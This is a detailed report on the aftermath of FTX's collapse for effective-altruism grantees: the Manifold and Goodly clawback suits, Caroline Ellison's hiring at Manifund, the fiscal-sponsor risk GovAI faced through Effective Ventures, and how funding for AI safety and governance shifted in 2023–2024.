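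The argument continued after most recipients no longer had to fear a lawsuit. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* was written by a grantee who had about $6,000 left from a $33,000 grant when the estate's deadline for suing passed in 2024. It concludes that the grantee could not keep money that came from theft and should return it to the estate or donate it elsewhere.

### Manifold's grant and the charity that grew out of it

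Manifold's users bet play money on questions such as whether a bill will pass, and the resulting prices are rough estimates of probability. In March 2022 the company applied to the Future Fund for $500,000, according to Protos' *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M*. The money was for a programme that let successful traders choose which charities received donations. The Future Fund also invested $1 million in the company itself.

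Chen has written that the charity programme ran for about two years and gave away most of the grant. The three largest recipients were GiveWell (about $61,000), the Long-Term Future Fund (about $38,000) and Rethink Priorities (about $27,000). Together they got about a quarter of the $500,000. Chen says he offered to return what was left.

If the programme started in 2022 and ran for two years, some of these donations must have gone out after FTX failed, when lawyers were advising grantees not to spend the money. This is the main moral difference between Manifold's conduct and ARC's. Traders may have earned the right to direct some of the donations by then, and charities benefited from them, but FTX's customers also had a claim to the money.

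Manifold for Charity, the charity behind the programme, is now called Manifund and began regranting in 2023. Its regrantors write an explanation for each grant, and staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. The process was meant to take less than two weeks. Unlike at the Future Fund, anyone could donate to a regrantor's budget.

At first, this probably did not make regranting less dependent on one rich person. Longterm Wiki lists $1.5 million from a single anonymous donor in May 2023 and $2.06 million distributed over the year, though nobody has checked these entries. The programme started with about 12 regrantors, compared with more than 100 at the Future Fund. By September 2026, Manifund had funded nearly 500 projects with almost $20 million, according to its own data. The Future Fund had committed more than six times as much in four months.

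### The suit against Manifold

The estate sued Manifold on 8 November 2024, days before its deadline. OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024) lists the case under "$508K Fraudulent Transfers", with FTX Trading, Alameda Research and two other FTX companies as plaintiffs. The source of the $8,000 above the grant is unclear.

Protos reported that in July 2025 the estate added Manifold for Charity as a defendant and raised its demand to "no less than $1,508,000". The increase is exactly $1 million, so the estate is probably now trying to recover its investment as well as the grant.

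No ruling on the merits of the Manifold case appears to be public. The best guide to the legal arguments is the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant's Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, issued on 27 February 2026 in a parallel suit against Goodly Labs. The four companies that sued Manifold filed both suits on the same day. Goodly, a non-profit that the estate describes as focused on AI, received $500,000 in March 2022 and $185,000 on 17 October, less than four weeks before FTX failed. By 2026 the FTX Recovery Trust had taken over the Goodly suit under the bankruptcy plan.

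| Question | Goodly's position | The trust's position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose money was it? | It came from the foundation, which was not bankrupt | It belonged to the bankrupt companies and only passed through the foundation | Claim goes ahead |
| Did the grants further the fraud? | The complaint does not connect them to it | They improved the insiders' reputations while the fraud continued | Claim goes ahead |
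| Was it unjust for Goodly to keep the money? | Goodly was an innocent recipient | The facts behind the fraudulent transfer claims are enough | Dismissed, but the trust could ask to amend it |

On the first question, Chief Judge Karen Owens pointed to allegations that the same insiders controlled the foundation and the companies, that they funded the foundation mainly with misused customer deposits, and that the money passed through it to Goodly on the same day. If the allegations are true, the foundation's separate legal existence may not protect grantees. This also makes the 2022 worry about repaying the wrong entity look less serious in hindsight, though grantees could not have known how a judge would see it.

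On the second question, Owens reasoned that a good public image could help hide the fraud and attract outside investors, whose money could help cover the shortfall the insiders had left in the companies' accounts. This reasoning is awkward for charities generally, because if a grantee argues that FTX got a better reputation in exchange for the grant, the trust can use the same fact as evidence that the grant was part of the fraud.

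Goodly's innocence helped it on the third question. The trust had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong, and under Delaware law a claim of unjust enrichment usually requires more than an innocent recipient. But that claim was only an alternative way for the trust to recover the same money.

The ruling does not require Goodly to pay. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, and the trust still has to prove them. The estate relied on fraudulent transfer law even for the October payment, which fell well within the 90-day window for preference claims. The lawyers who had doubted in 2022 that grantees would face preference claims were right about this case, although Goodly was still sued.

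Manifold may have arguments that Goodly lacks. FTX presumably got a stake in the company for its $1 million, so Manifold can more easily argue that FTX received fair value. The estate also added the charity and the extra million about eight months after its deadline. US courts sometimes treat an amended complaint as if the plaintiff had filed it on the original date, mainly when it concerns the same events, but they are stricter about new defendants. The grant looks harder to defend, because FTX got little in return.

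Chen wrote in 2026 that the case was still in litigation and might continue for months or longer. Manifund then held an estimated $6 million to $8 million, most of it assigned to donors' accounts or particular projects. It could freely use only about $400,000, enough for three to six months of running costs. The estate's full demand was almost four times that amount, though Manifold, the other defendant, might pay some of it. Chen was considering a large personal donation to help resolve the suit.

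### Caroline Ellison joins Manifund

On 11 September 2026, with the suit unresolved, Manifund announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research. Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud and conspiracy in December 2022 and testified against Bankman-Fried. She began a two-year sentence in November 2024 and left prison in January 2026, according to The Block's *Former Alameda CEO Caroline Ellison joins nonprofit charity Manifund* (2026).

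Chen and Ellison (2026) disclosed in *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* that Ellison had started a work trial there on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August. Until the announcement, she had dealt with Manifund's users under the name "Carol", which Chen called a "minor deception" and apologized for. He wrote that he believed in redemption, felt a debt to the Future Fund, and needed capable staff. Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions in Manifund's database. She wrote that she was deeply sorry for what she had done and understood why people might not want to work with her.

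Many people in effective altruism were angry. Cate Hall, an early commenter, expected the decision to damage Manifund and other organizations in the movement. Another commenter objected that most of Chen's reasons were personal and asked whether he had considered other candidates.

Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, responded that a recent conviction for financial fraud would disqualify someone from a finance role at his organization. He believed in second chances, but thought that Ellison had not yet earned the community's trust and that a job with influence over charitable money was the wrong way to start earning it. His organization would not give Manifund a platform through its programmes, including recruiting booths at its events, "for the foreseeable future".

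Chen called this response "entirely reasonable". He also pointed out that Manifund was a minor part of the movement: it had two full-time staff and had moved about $10 million in a year. Protos' *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems* reported that he was openly wondering whether the hiring could force Manifund to close.

The hiring may also complicate the lawsuit. In the Goodly case, the estate alleged that Ellison and three other insiders used donations to improve their image during the fraud. If the estate makes the same allegation against Manifold, her intentions in 2022 would be part of the case against her current employer, and either side might want her testimony.

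Chen seemed open to returning the full $500,000 if that would persuade people to accept her working at Manifund, even if the estate would settle for less. He doubted it would persuade them. On 23 November, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) illustrated its attack on the whole movement with a photograph of Ellison leaving court.

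## Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI: exposure through a shared legal entity

As far as public records show, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) had no FTX grant to return, but FTX's collapse put it at legal risk because it was then legally part of Effective Ventures, a pair of charities that had received $26.8 million from FTX and its foundation in 2022. For about a year, GovAI's legal position depended partly on negotiations over other projects' grants. It kept its funding and became independent in 2024.

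### How a claim spreads through a fiscal sponsor

A fiscal sponsor is a registered charity that acts as the legal entity for projects that don't have their own. Donors give money to the sponsor and ask it to spend the money on a particular project. The sponsor holds the money, employs the staff, signs the contracts and files the accounts. The project has its own name, director and budget, so it can look like a separate organization, but legally it is more like a department of the sponsor.

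Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists a $116,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to GovAI in the first half of 2023, with "Effective Ventures Foundation" as the receiving charity.

The arrangement matters in a bankruptcy because an estate can sue only a legal person. Suppose a sponsor houses Project A, which received $2 million from FTX and has spent it all, and Project B, which has $3 million from other donors. The estate can't sue Project A, so it sues the sponsor for the $2 million. The sponsor has only $500,000 in general reserves, which leaves it $1.5 million short, and the largest fund it holds is Project B's.

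Project B's donors may have given on condition that the sponsor use their money only for Project B. This condition offers some protection, but how much depends on the jurisdiction and the terms of the gift. Even if creditors can't claim the $3 million, the sponsor could become insolvent, and Project B would then lose its employer and its bank account.

### Effective Ventures in November 2022

Effective Ventures began in 2011 as the Centre for Effective Altruism, an umbrella for 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. The name Centre for Effective Altruism now belongs to one of its projects. By November 2022 Effective Ventures housed eleven projects and three independent researchers, according to *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* by Zachary Robinson. Robinson became chief executive of the US charity in January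 2023, so he is partly assessing his own work. The projects included GovAI, the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds, Longview Philanthropy, the magazine *Asterisk* and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety.

The UK and US charities were separate legal entities that worked closely together, which let projects employ people and offer donors tax relief in both countries. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' and Strategic Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) describes the UK charity as a company limited by guarantee. That form generally protects a charity's members from its debts but does not protect the charity's own money from creditors.

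Effective Ventures had grown much faster than its administration. Its projects had a combined budget of over $100 million, but it had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022 and covered every project in the UK. The US charity had no full-time in-house lawyer. Neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer board members made the executive decisions. Effective Ventures also had no policy for what would happen if one project endangered the others.

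The Future Fund awarded $13.94 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview, which together is more than Effective Ventures received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Unless part of Longview's grant went through another entity, some of the promised money never arrived.

In what Robinson calls an "embarrassing example", some projects in 2022 spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. They were in effect spending Effective Ventures' general funds, which had not been assigned to any project. A project that depended on FTX could therefore use up reserves that would otherwise have protected the others, even if the FTX estate never asked for any money back.

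### GovAI's legal and financial position

GovAI left the University of Oxford in 2021 and used Effective Ventures as a temporary home while it set up its own charity. GovAI's *Conflict of Interest* states that GovAI operated autonomously from the other projects but under the authority of Effective Ventures' trustees. GovAI had its own advisory board and was committed to following its recommendations, but they were not binding.

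According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given GovAI nearly $3 million by July 2022, about 80% of the funding listed there. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given more than $600,000, and EA Funds more than $170,000. GovAI's list of its main funders adds the Center for Emerging Risk Research and the Waking Up Foundation, but not FTX, and the Future Fund's public list does not include GovAI. A small or late FTX grant could be missing from all three lists, but a large one probably would not be.

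GovAI was not short of money in 2023. According to its *Annual Report 2023* (2024), it drew on $4.2 million in donations that year and spent $3.9 million. Its income may have included part of a $3 million grant that Open Philanthropy made in May, but Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023) does not give a payment schedule. GovAI did not need anyone to replace a lost FTX grant, though the Legal Priorities Project might have wanted such help.

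GovAI was at risk because its sponsor, Effective Ventures, could have faced a claim for the $26.8 million it had received in FTX money, almost seven times GovAI's spending for the year. GovAI's real exposure was probably smaller, because Effective Ventures' UK charity had received only $4.2 million of that sum and its US charity the rest. GovAI worked mainly from Oxford, and if the UK charity held most of GovAI's money, a claim against the US charity would not automatically have reached those funds.

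### Restrictions after the collapse

Effective Ventures' lawyers repeatedly warned it that public statements carried legal risk. In November and December 2022, staff of every project needed central approval to say anything publicly about FTX. The charities loosened this policy slightly in late December and much more in February 2023. After that, staff needed approval only to comment on Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX or on its legal structure.

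The policy was strict partly because any lawsuit resulting from public statements would have affected every project, including those with nothing to gain from a public discussion of FTX. Some people at the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted to explain what had happened, and MacAskill tried several times to publish something. Robinson thinks the policy was too conservative and damaged trust within effective altruism, but he is unsure whether adopting it was a mistake.

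The policy was probably a minor nuisance for GovAI, because its researchers needed to talk about AI, not FTX. They produced or contributed to more than 60 pieces of work between January 2023 and March 2024. The policy would have mattered more if a journalist or official had asked GovAI about its sponsor's FTX money, since staff could not have answered freely.

Effective Ventures also set new conditions for when projects could spend money and required them to keep enough in reserve to survive another crisis. GovAI, which had multi-year support from its main funders, could presumably meet the reserve requirement more easily than a project that had counted on FTX.

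Effective Ventures also began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000 to any of its projects. It kept a central list of people whose money it would refuse. These checks added a step to GovAI's efforts to rely less on a few large donors. Robinson doubts that they would have uncovered the fraud at FTX. He thinks that would have required at least an expert financial audit.

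There is no sign that Effective Ventures stopped GovAI from hiring for long. During 2023 GovAI hired a head of operations, a recruitment specialist and its first staff researcher on the effects of automation on work. It also took 24 people into its three-month fellowships, twice as many as in 2022. Effective Ventures' operations staff were overworked, so GovAI might have grown faster without the crisis, but GovAI's annual report does not mention any delay.

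### The settlement

On 19 November 2022 the UK charity told the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX and related entities. That was about $4.2 million at the exchange rate of the time, almost exactly what it later returned. The trustees set the money aside. According to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), they also obtained a "Defence against Money Laundering" from the National Crime Agency. In Britain, dealing with suspected proceeds of crime can be an offence, and this procedure protects people who report their suspicions first.

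The US charity had much more to repay. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reports that in November 2023 FTX asked the Delaware bankruptcy court to approve a settlement of more than $22.5 million with the charity. A month later, *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) announced that the two charities had together paid $26,786,503, the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

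The Charity Commission's figure of $4,246,503 covers only the UK charity's payment. A forum user later noted in habryka's quick takes that this figure seemed to conflict with Robinson's total. Subtracting the UK payment from that total leaves exactly $22,540,000 for the US charity, which matches the press reports.

Effective Ventures repaid all the FTX money it had received, whereas Lightcone reportedly returned about 40%. One possible reason is that Beckstead and MacAskill, who worked with the FTX Foundation, were also Effective Ventures trustees. Both stayed out of its decisions about FTX after the collapse, but their roles would have made it harder to present the charities as ordinary recipients with no close ties to FTX. Effective Ventures may also have thought that full repayment was right, or worth the money to avoid a lawsuit.

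In return, Effective Ventures expected the settlements to "permanently resolve matters" between both charities and the estate, according to *EV updates*, which does not set out the terms of any release. Such a resolution would normally protect a project such as GovAI too, because the project and its sponsor are the same legal person.

Donors to the other projects did not pay for the settlement. According to Robinson, all the money came either from FTX or from a donor who knew about and supported this use of it. He did not name any such donor or say how much of the bill their money covered. GovAI therefore seems to have avoided the danger in the hypothetical case above, but this depended on FTX money still in the bank and a donor's willingness to help.

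### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry into the UK charity, GovAI's legal parent, on 19 December 2022. It examined whether the charity's assets were at risk and how the trustees had managed conflicts of interest. The inquiry lasted 17 months and was still open while GovAI staff were advising the British government on the Bletchley summit.

The inquiry also covered a second matter, unrelated to FTX, after the UK charity reported a past safeguarding incident that involved a former trustee.

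In its report of 22 May 2024, the Charity Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX failed. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests. But it also found several weaknesses:

- It was sometimes unclear whether the two trustees with FTX roles were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation.
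- New trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts of interest until October 2022, a month before the collapse.
- The charity did not consistently follow or review its financial policies as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022.

Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report and said that the inquiry had found no wrongdoing. That statement is fair but leaves out the weaknesses. Two of them also mattered to GovAI, because a project inside a fiscal sponsor depends on the sponsor's trustees and accounts, however carefully the project manages its own affairs.

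### The break-up

In December 2023, Effective Ventures announced the settlement and said that all its projects would become independent. Most of them wanted to leave. Their needs also differed too much for one set of rules, since some made grants or sought publicity while others did neither. A large pool of money also attracts lawsuits, which affect everyone who shares it.

GovAI completed its separation from Effective Ventures in 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), GovAI set up a US charity and a UK subsidiary, turned its advisory board into a formal board of directors, and took over the administration that Effective Ventures had done for it. It reported no disruption to its programmes. OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*, a copy of the charity register from May 2026, still lists the UK charity that GovAI left as registered.

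Becoming independent of Effective Ventures added to GovAI's costs. In 2024, GovAI's operations team more than doubled, and the organization spent roughly $790,000 on contract services, including legal costs, which was about 13% of its $6.07 million in total spending. GovAI does not say how much of this was due to the separation, and it would have needed more administrators anyway because its full-time staff grew from about 20 to 30 that year.

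Fiscal sponsorship had spared projects these costs. A new research group could start work without first setting up companies in two countries, recruiting a board and learning employment law. Even during the crisis, some organizations asked to join Effective Ventures, and some project leaders said they were still glad to have joined. Small projects probably lost the most from the break-up, because they now have to pay for administration they used to share.

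Sharing a legal entity also had disadvantages. Legal fees for an independent investigation into Effective Ventures' relationship with FTX, and for related work, exceeded $750,000. The investigation found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. The boards met twice a week for many months, and staff spent time on the crisis that they could have spent supporting projects. On its own, GovAI would probably have avoided nearly all of these burdens, though an organization with FTX money would still have faced some of them.

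GovAI may still have benefited financially overall, since Effective Ventures handled its administration while it was small and the settlement did not take GovAI's donors' money. But the arrangement was bad for GovAI in terms of risk, because it shared a legal entity with projects that relied heavily on FTX, even though it had other funders and apparently no FTX money. Robinson wrote that GovAI and Longview had "very little" to gain from belonging to the same entity, and that he was glad they no longer did.

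He still thinks fiscal sponsors can be useful, and that projects should look for them outside effective altruism as well. An outside sponsor's other projects could also take money from a fraudulent donor, but they would be less likely to share GovAI's funders. A single bankruptcy would therefore be less likely to threaten both GovAI's sponsor and its income.

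## Open Philanthropy and the other funders who remained

GovAI kept its income through the crisis largely because its main donor, Open Philanthropy, had never taken money from FTX. Groups that had relied on the Future Fund needed a new funder, and only Open Philanthropy was large enough to try to fill that role. It replaced some of the lost money, but it also raised its standards for new grants and had too few staff to expand much in 2023. Total funding for AI safety and governance probably fell a little that year, and it was far below what funders had expected before the collapse.

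### The pause and the higher bar

Open Philanthropy's assets were already shrinking when FTX failed. They lost about half their value during 2022, largely because Meta's share price fell. Open Philanthropy had also counted on the Future Fund in its own plans, predicting that the fund would eventually give tens of billions of dollars to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics and AI disasters, according to *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024). The collapse led it to cut its estimate of total future funding for this work by more than half.

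Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, explained why a drop in available funding called for stricter standards. If funders support the best projects first, a loss of money leaves some good projects unfunded, and the next dollar can go to one of those instead of a weaker one. Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money available. When expected funding halves, the next dollar does about twice as much good, so a funder should turn down grants it would have made a year earlier.

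In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and the growth of the longtermist community. It still made some urgent grants that seemed likely to pass any new standard. The pause ended around the turn of the year. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive, described the new rules on 30 January in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023).

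Open Philanthropy's staff had ranked nearly all of its grants from the previous 18 months, together with some that FTX-linked funders had made. When comparing two grants, they gave the higher rank to the one they would keep if they could make only one. They then divided the list into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything above each cut-off with what Open Philanthropy could afford over the next 20 to 50 years. From then on, it would fund any grant as good as those in the top four tiers. It would fund fifth-tier grants only under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate.

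About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have passed outright, or about 70% counting the fifth tier. Karnofsky's best guess was 55%. He did not think the other 45% had been bad grants, but a group could now lose its funding even if its work had not got worse. He expected more grants than usual to end, with time for the recipients to plan. He also expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder.

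Open Philanthropy did not publish the tiers. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, wrote that it was therefore more hesitant to found groups that would depend on Open Philanthropy's longtermist teams, because nobody outside Open Philanthropy knew what those teams would fund. Others replied that if the tiers were public, readers would treat the tier of one grant as a verdict on the whole organization that received it. Both concerns seem reasonable, but the first was more pressing in early 2023, when a new AI policy group had almost nowhere else to apply for funding.

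### Emergency applications

Within a week of the bankruptcy filing, Open Philanthropy also opened a special application process for FTX's grantees. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022) invited applications from people whose money had never arrived and from people who wanted to set aside what they had received. Others affected by the collapse could also apply, such as a project that expected a share of another group's FTX grant. Applicants' work had to concern biosecurity, AI risk or the longtermist community. The form was short, and applicants could attach the proposal they had already sent to the Future Fund.

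Open Philanthropy judged requests from people who had lost FTX grants by the same standard as its other longtermist grants. That standard was rising, and Open Philanthropy warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the requests, though it promised to consider the benefits of stability and continuity. It aimed to meet applicants' deadlines, or to answer within six weeks if the request was not urgent.

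One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could help more cheaply by promising to cover grantees' losses if the FTX estate reclaimed their money. Most grantees might never have needed the payment, and they could have kept spending in the meantime. An Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the organization did not expect to offer this, "for various reasons". Another commenter gave the plausible reason that people are more willing to sue an insured defendant and less willing to settle for a small sum. A guarantee from a foundation with billions of dollars could therefore have made lawsuits against grantees more likely.

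It is unclear how many applicants succeeded or how much they received. A reader asked about this below the announcement five months later, but nobody replied there. Open Philanthropy lists $753,162 for former FTX grantees who needed help changing careers, but it records grants to organizations separately and gives no total for the programme.

Ajeya Cotra, who had started making grants at Open Philanthropy in October 2022, wrote in its *New roles on my team* (2023) that she was soon working full-time on "FTXFF bailout grants" and that a more normal programme resumed only in late January. Stern, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, offered outside donors with six-figure sums a choice between paying into its bailout effort and receiving suitable applications directly. He noted that money given the first way would in effect replace Open Philanthropy's own spending, so a donor who wanted to rescue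 additional grantees had to choose the second.

Open Philanthropy's large grants of spring 2023 were probably more important to AI governance groups than the emergency programme. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) reports a $6.9 million grant in April to Epoch, which it counts among the groups doing non-technical work. The Center for AI Safety got $4 million that month, and GovAI got $3 million in May. The grants did not closely match what groups had lost in the FTX collapse. GovAI had apparently never had an FTX grant, while the Legal Priorities Project, which had lost a main funder, got far less.

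### The smaller funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Jaan Tallinn's main channel for grants, increased its giving sharply. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* (2023) reports that it gave roughly $18 million in 2022 and $21 million in the first half of 2023, with another $9 million to $21 million expected by the end of the year. McAleese estimates that about $30 million of its 2023 grants went to AI safety, more than half of what it had given the field since 2019. Recipients included GovAI, AI Impacts ($341,000) and the Campaign for Responsible AI ($250,000). Tallinn's priorities in July 2023 seemed to favour governance work.

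The Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money. It made 327 grants worth $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, according to the payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Applications rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023. At the end of 2022, the fund raised its bar for funding to a level that would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year.

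Even so, the fund was spending about $1 million a month in the spring. On 3 July it had $992,870 left, enough for one more month at that rate. It paused roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that had passed the new bar, and asked donors for at least $10 million for the coming year. In September a fund manager still reported a gap of $450,000 a month. McAleese puts the fund's 2023 total at $6.67 million. If it spent $3 million of that from March to May, it averaged only about $400,000 a month over the rest of the year.

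Part of this shortage had little to do with FTX. Open Philanthropy had supplied 40% to 45% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, and the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked there. The two organizations wanted to be more independent of each other, so Bergal planned to step down by October. Open Philanthropy also replaced its direct funding with a six-month offer to add two dollars for every dollar small donors gave, up to $3.5 million. The fund had to find many new donors in the year after FTX had made such donations look less attractive.

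The shortage had little effect on established policy groups, because the fund's median AI grant was only $25,000 and most of its money went to individuals and small projects. The commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship had also criticized the fund for ignoring policy work. The shortage hurt people trying to enter the field, some of whom might have joined governance groups a year or two later.

### Did total funding fall in 2023?

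The best public estimates come from McAleese, who added up grants from funders' databases and updated his figures in January 2025. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also includes his 2024 figures in a discussion below the main text. The figures for technical grants come from Cotra and, for 2024, from an Open Philanthropy job advertisement. No comparable breakdown is available for 2021, which would be a poor baseline anyway because cryptocurrency owners made very large one-off gifts that year. These included $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which McAleese leaves out of his totals.

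| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | up to $32M | none | none |
| Open Philanthropy, AI safety and governance | no comparable figure | $46M | $63.6M |
| Open Philanthropy, technical research only | about $25M | about $25M by October | $40M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $18M for all causes | $30M | $13.2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $6M | $4.3M | $4M |
| **Total without double counting** | **probably about $100M** | **$80M** | **$81M** |

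The Long-Term Future Fund's figure for 2022 assumes that it spent at its average rate for the 16 months and that two thirds of the money went to AI, the share McAleese uses for 2023. The total for 2022 assumes that Open Philanthropy spent about as much on AI that year as in 2023. Cotra's figures suggest that this was true of technical research, and Berger wrote that spending on catastrophic risks as a whole had not "increased much yet" in 2023.

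On these figures, funding fell by about a fifth in 2023. The field lost up to $32 million from the Future Fund and about $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, and gained at least $12 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In July 2023 McAleese had projected that funding from the major funders would fall by about 30%. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* agreed that some decline was likely but doubted it would be that large, because the projection seemed to allow too little for Open Philanthropy.

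The fall in usable money was probably smaller. The $32 million counts grants announced up to August 2022, and some of them, such as the one to AI Impacts, never arrived. If grantees never received, or had to return, half of this money, the drop shrinks to about $6 million.

The totals are also too low, because Open Philanthropy does not publish all its grants. In *Open Phil’s GCR team is growing*, Rosenfeld and maura (2025) expected Open Philanthropy to give well over $500 million for AI and biosecurity in 2025, more than 60% above 2024. That implies roughly $300 million in 2024, compared with $63.6 million for AI in the table. Biosecurity accounts for some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Counting any unpublished Open Philanthropy grants from 2022 would reduce both the Future Fund's share of that year's total and the percentage fall.

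Open Philanthropy's governance grants are hard to separate from its other AI grants. Excluding technical research, its AI grants came to at most about $21 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, but these totals include training and other support. Governance groups probably did better than the field as a whole. The grants to Epoch and GovAI in spring 2023 totaled $9.9 million, more than twice what the Future Fund had awarded for governance on the wider count.

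Later data do not establish whether the remaining funders gave more or less after 2022. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) combined four funders' databases and adjusted for inflation. A reader calculated that longtermist grants were 13% lower in 2024 than in 2022, even excluding the Future Fund. But when the compiler added other donors and Open Philanthropy's unpublished grants, the apparent decline in overall giving disappeared. A rough breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants also showed more money for AI than in earlier years.

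*Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* put the loss at several hundred million dollars a year, across all causes, relative to expectations in 2022. A group that had hired or signed a lease expecting the field to grow quickly could be in trouble even if total funding had stayed the same. Berger was glad to leave some of those expectations behind. He wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of some FTX-era funding, and admitted that FTX's apparent wealth had lowered Open Philanthropy's own standards.

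### Who went without

In 2023, some academics at leading universities were still without money the Future Fund had promised them, while others were trying to repay their grants before anyone ordered them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. At least 20 researchers had been awarded more than $100,000 each. University projects accounted for over $13 million, about a tenth of the Future Fund's total in June 2022.

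Open Philanthropy's emergency process could help only some of the Future Fund's grantees. The Future Fund had also supported work outside the three eligible areas, so a researcher on economic growth did not qualify. Open Philanthropy contacted some grantees in global health and animal welfare individually, but did not say it had done the same in other fields.

Probably few of the stranded academics worked on AI governance, since Olle Häggström was the only university researcher in the narrow count of the Future Fund's governance grants. It is unclear whether FTX paid him in full.

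Some individuals replaced their lost FTX funding by combining money from other funders. In the comments on Berger's review, a participant whom others identified as the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda wrote that an FTX grant for a fixed period of research had fallen through. Another grantmaker covered part of the cost, and Open Philanthropy paid the rest. People without a track record in the field had a harder time because the Long-Term Future Fund, the obvious place for them to apply, was running out of money by the summer.

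### Money, staff and time in 2023

Open Philanthropy resumed funding at about the time public interest in AI grew. It had lifted its funding pause by January 2023, and the open letter calling for a pause in AI development came out on 22 March. Grants to Epoch and the Center for AI Safety followed in April, and GovAI's came in May, the month Sam Altman testified before the Senate. But grantees still had to advertise jobs, interview candidates and wait for new staff to start, so very little of this money can have produced extra policy work before the summer. Some of it could have done so before the Bletchley summit in November.

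Open Philanthropy was short of staff. Berger wrote that its grants for catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff who made them had only doubled. He concluded that it had hired too slowly and could not pursue all the opportunities that interest in AI had created. In October 2023 the AI governance team had five members. Cotra had been the only staff member working mainly on technical AI safety until a week before she wrote, and had not had time to open a general call for applications. She thought her area's grants could easily double with more staff.

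Open Philanthropy announced a hiring round for more than 20 positions in late September 2023 and was close to making 10 to 15 hires the following March, so most of the new staff arrived after the Bletchley summit in November 2023. FTX's collapse caused part of the delay, because the emergency applications that followed took up Cotra's first months in the job, just after ChatGPT came out.

Smaller grantmakers, by contrast, were short of money. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in July 2023 that grantmakers had told him for years that they lacked good projects, but that within a month or two they had begun to lack money instead. He was relying mostly on word of mouth. Two new funding programmes, Lightspeed Grants and the Nonlinear Network, received about 600 and 500 applications and funded relatively few. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* points out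 that this is weak evidence of a shortage, because many of the rejected applications may not have been good enough.

These accounts are compatible. New groups struggled to get funding because Open Philanthropy had money but not enough time to investigate new applicants, while the funds that could consider a $25,000 request from a stranger had little money.

The governance groups' own reports also show different financial positions depending on who funded each group. GovAI had enough money to grow in 2023, while AI Impacts had to raise more to get through the year. The Legal Priorities Project had said its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers, but by December its low reserves were at least as serious a problem.

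Experienced people were scarce even where money was available. McAleese cites SERI MATS, a training programme for technical researchers that cost less than $1 million. It had 460 applicants in summer 2023 and accepted about 60. He thinks a shortage of people who could mentor or run such a programme limited it.

More money would eventually have produced more mentors, as junior staff became senior, but not within a year. A secure Future Fund might have let several smaller groups hire in early 2023 and spared them from fundraising, but it could not have supplied many people with ten years' experience of AI law in time for the first hearings.

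### From two large donors to one

After November 2022, an AI governance group that Open Philanthropy rejected could no longer turn to another funder of similar size. This made the groups dependent on the judgement of a few people and the fortune of one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Berger wrote that the two had become more involved, and that their views would now affect some decisions that staff would until recently have made alone. Good Ventures, their foundation, later decided to stop funding several smaller causes. These causes made up less than 5% of its grants, but Open Philanthropy apologized in a post to the affected grantees for the unwelcome surprise.

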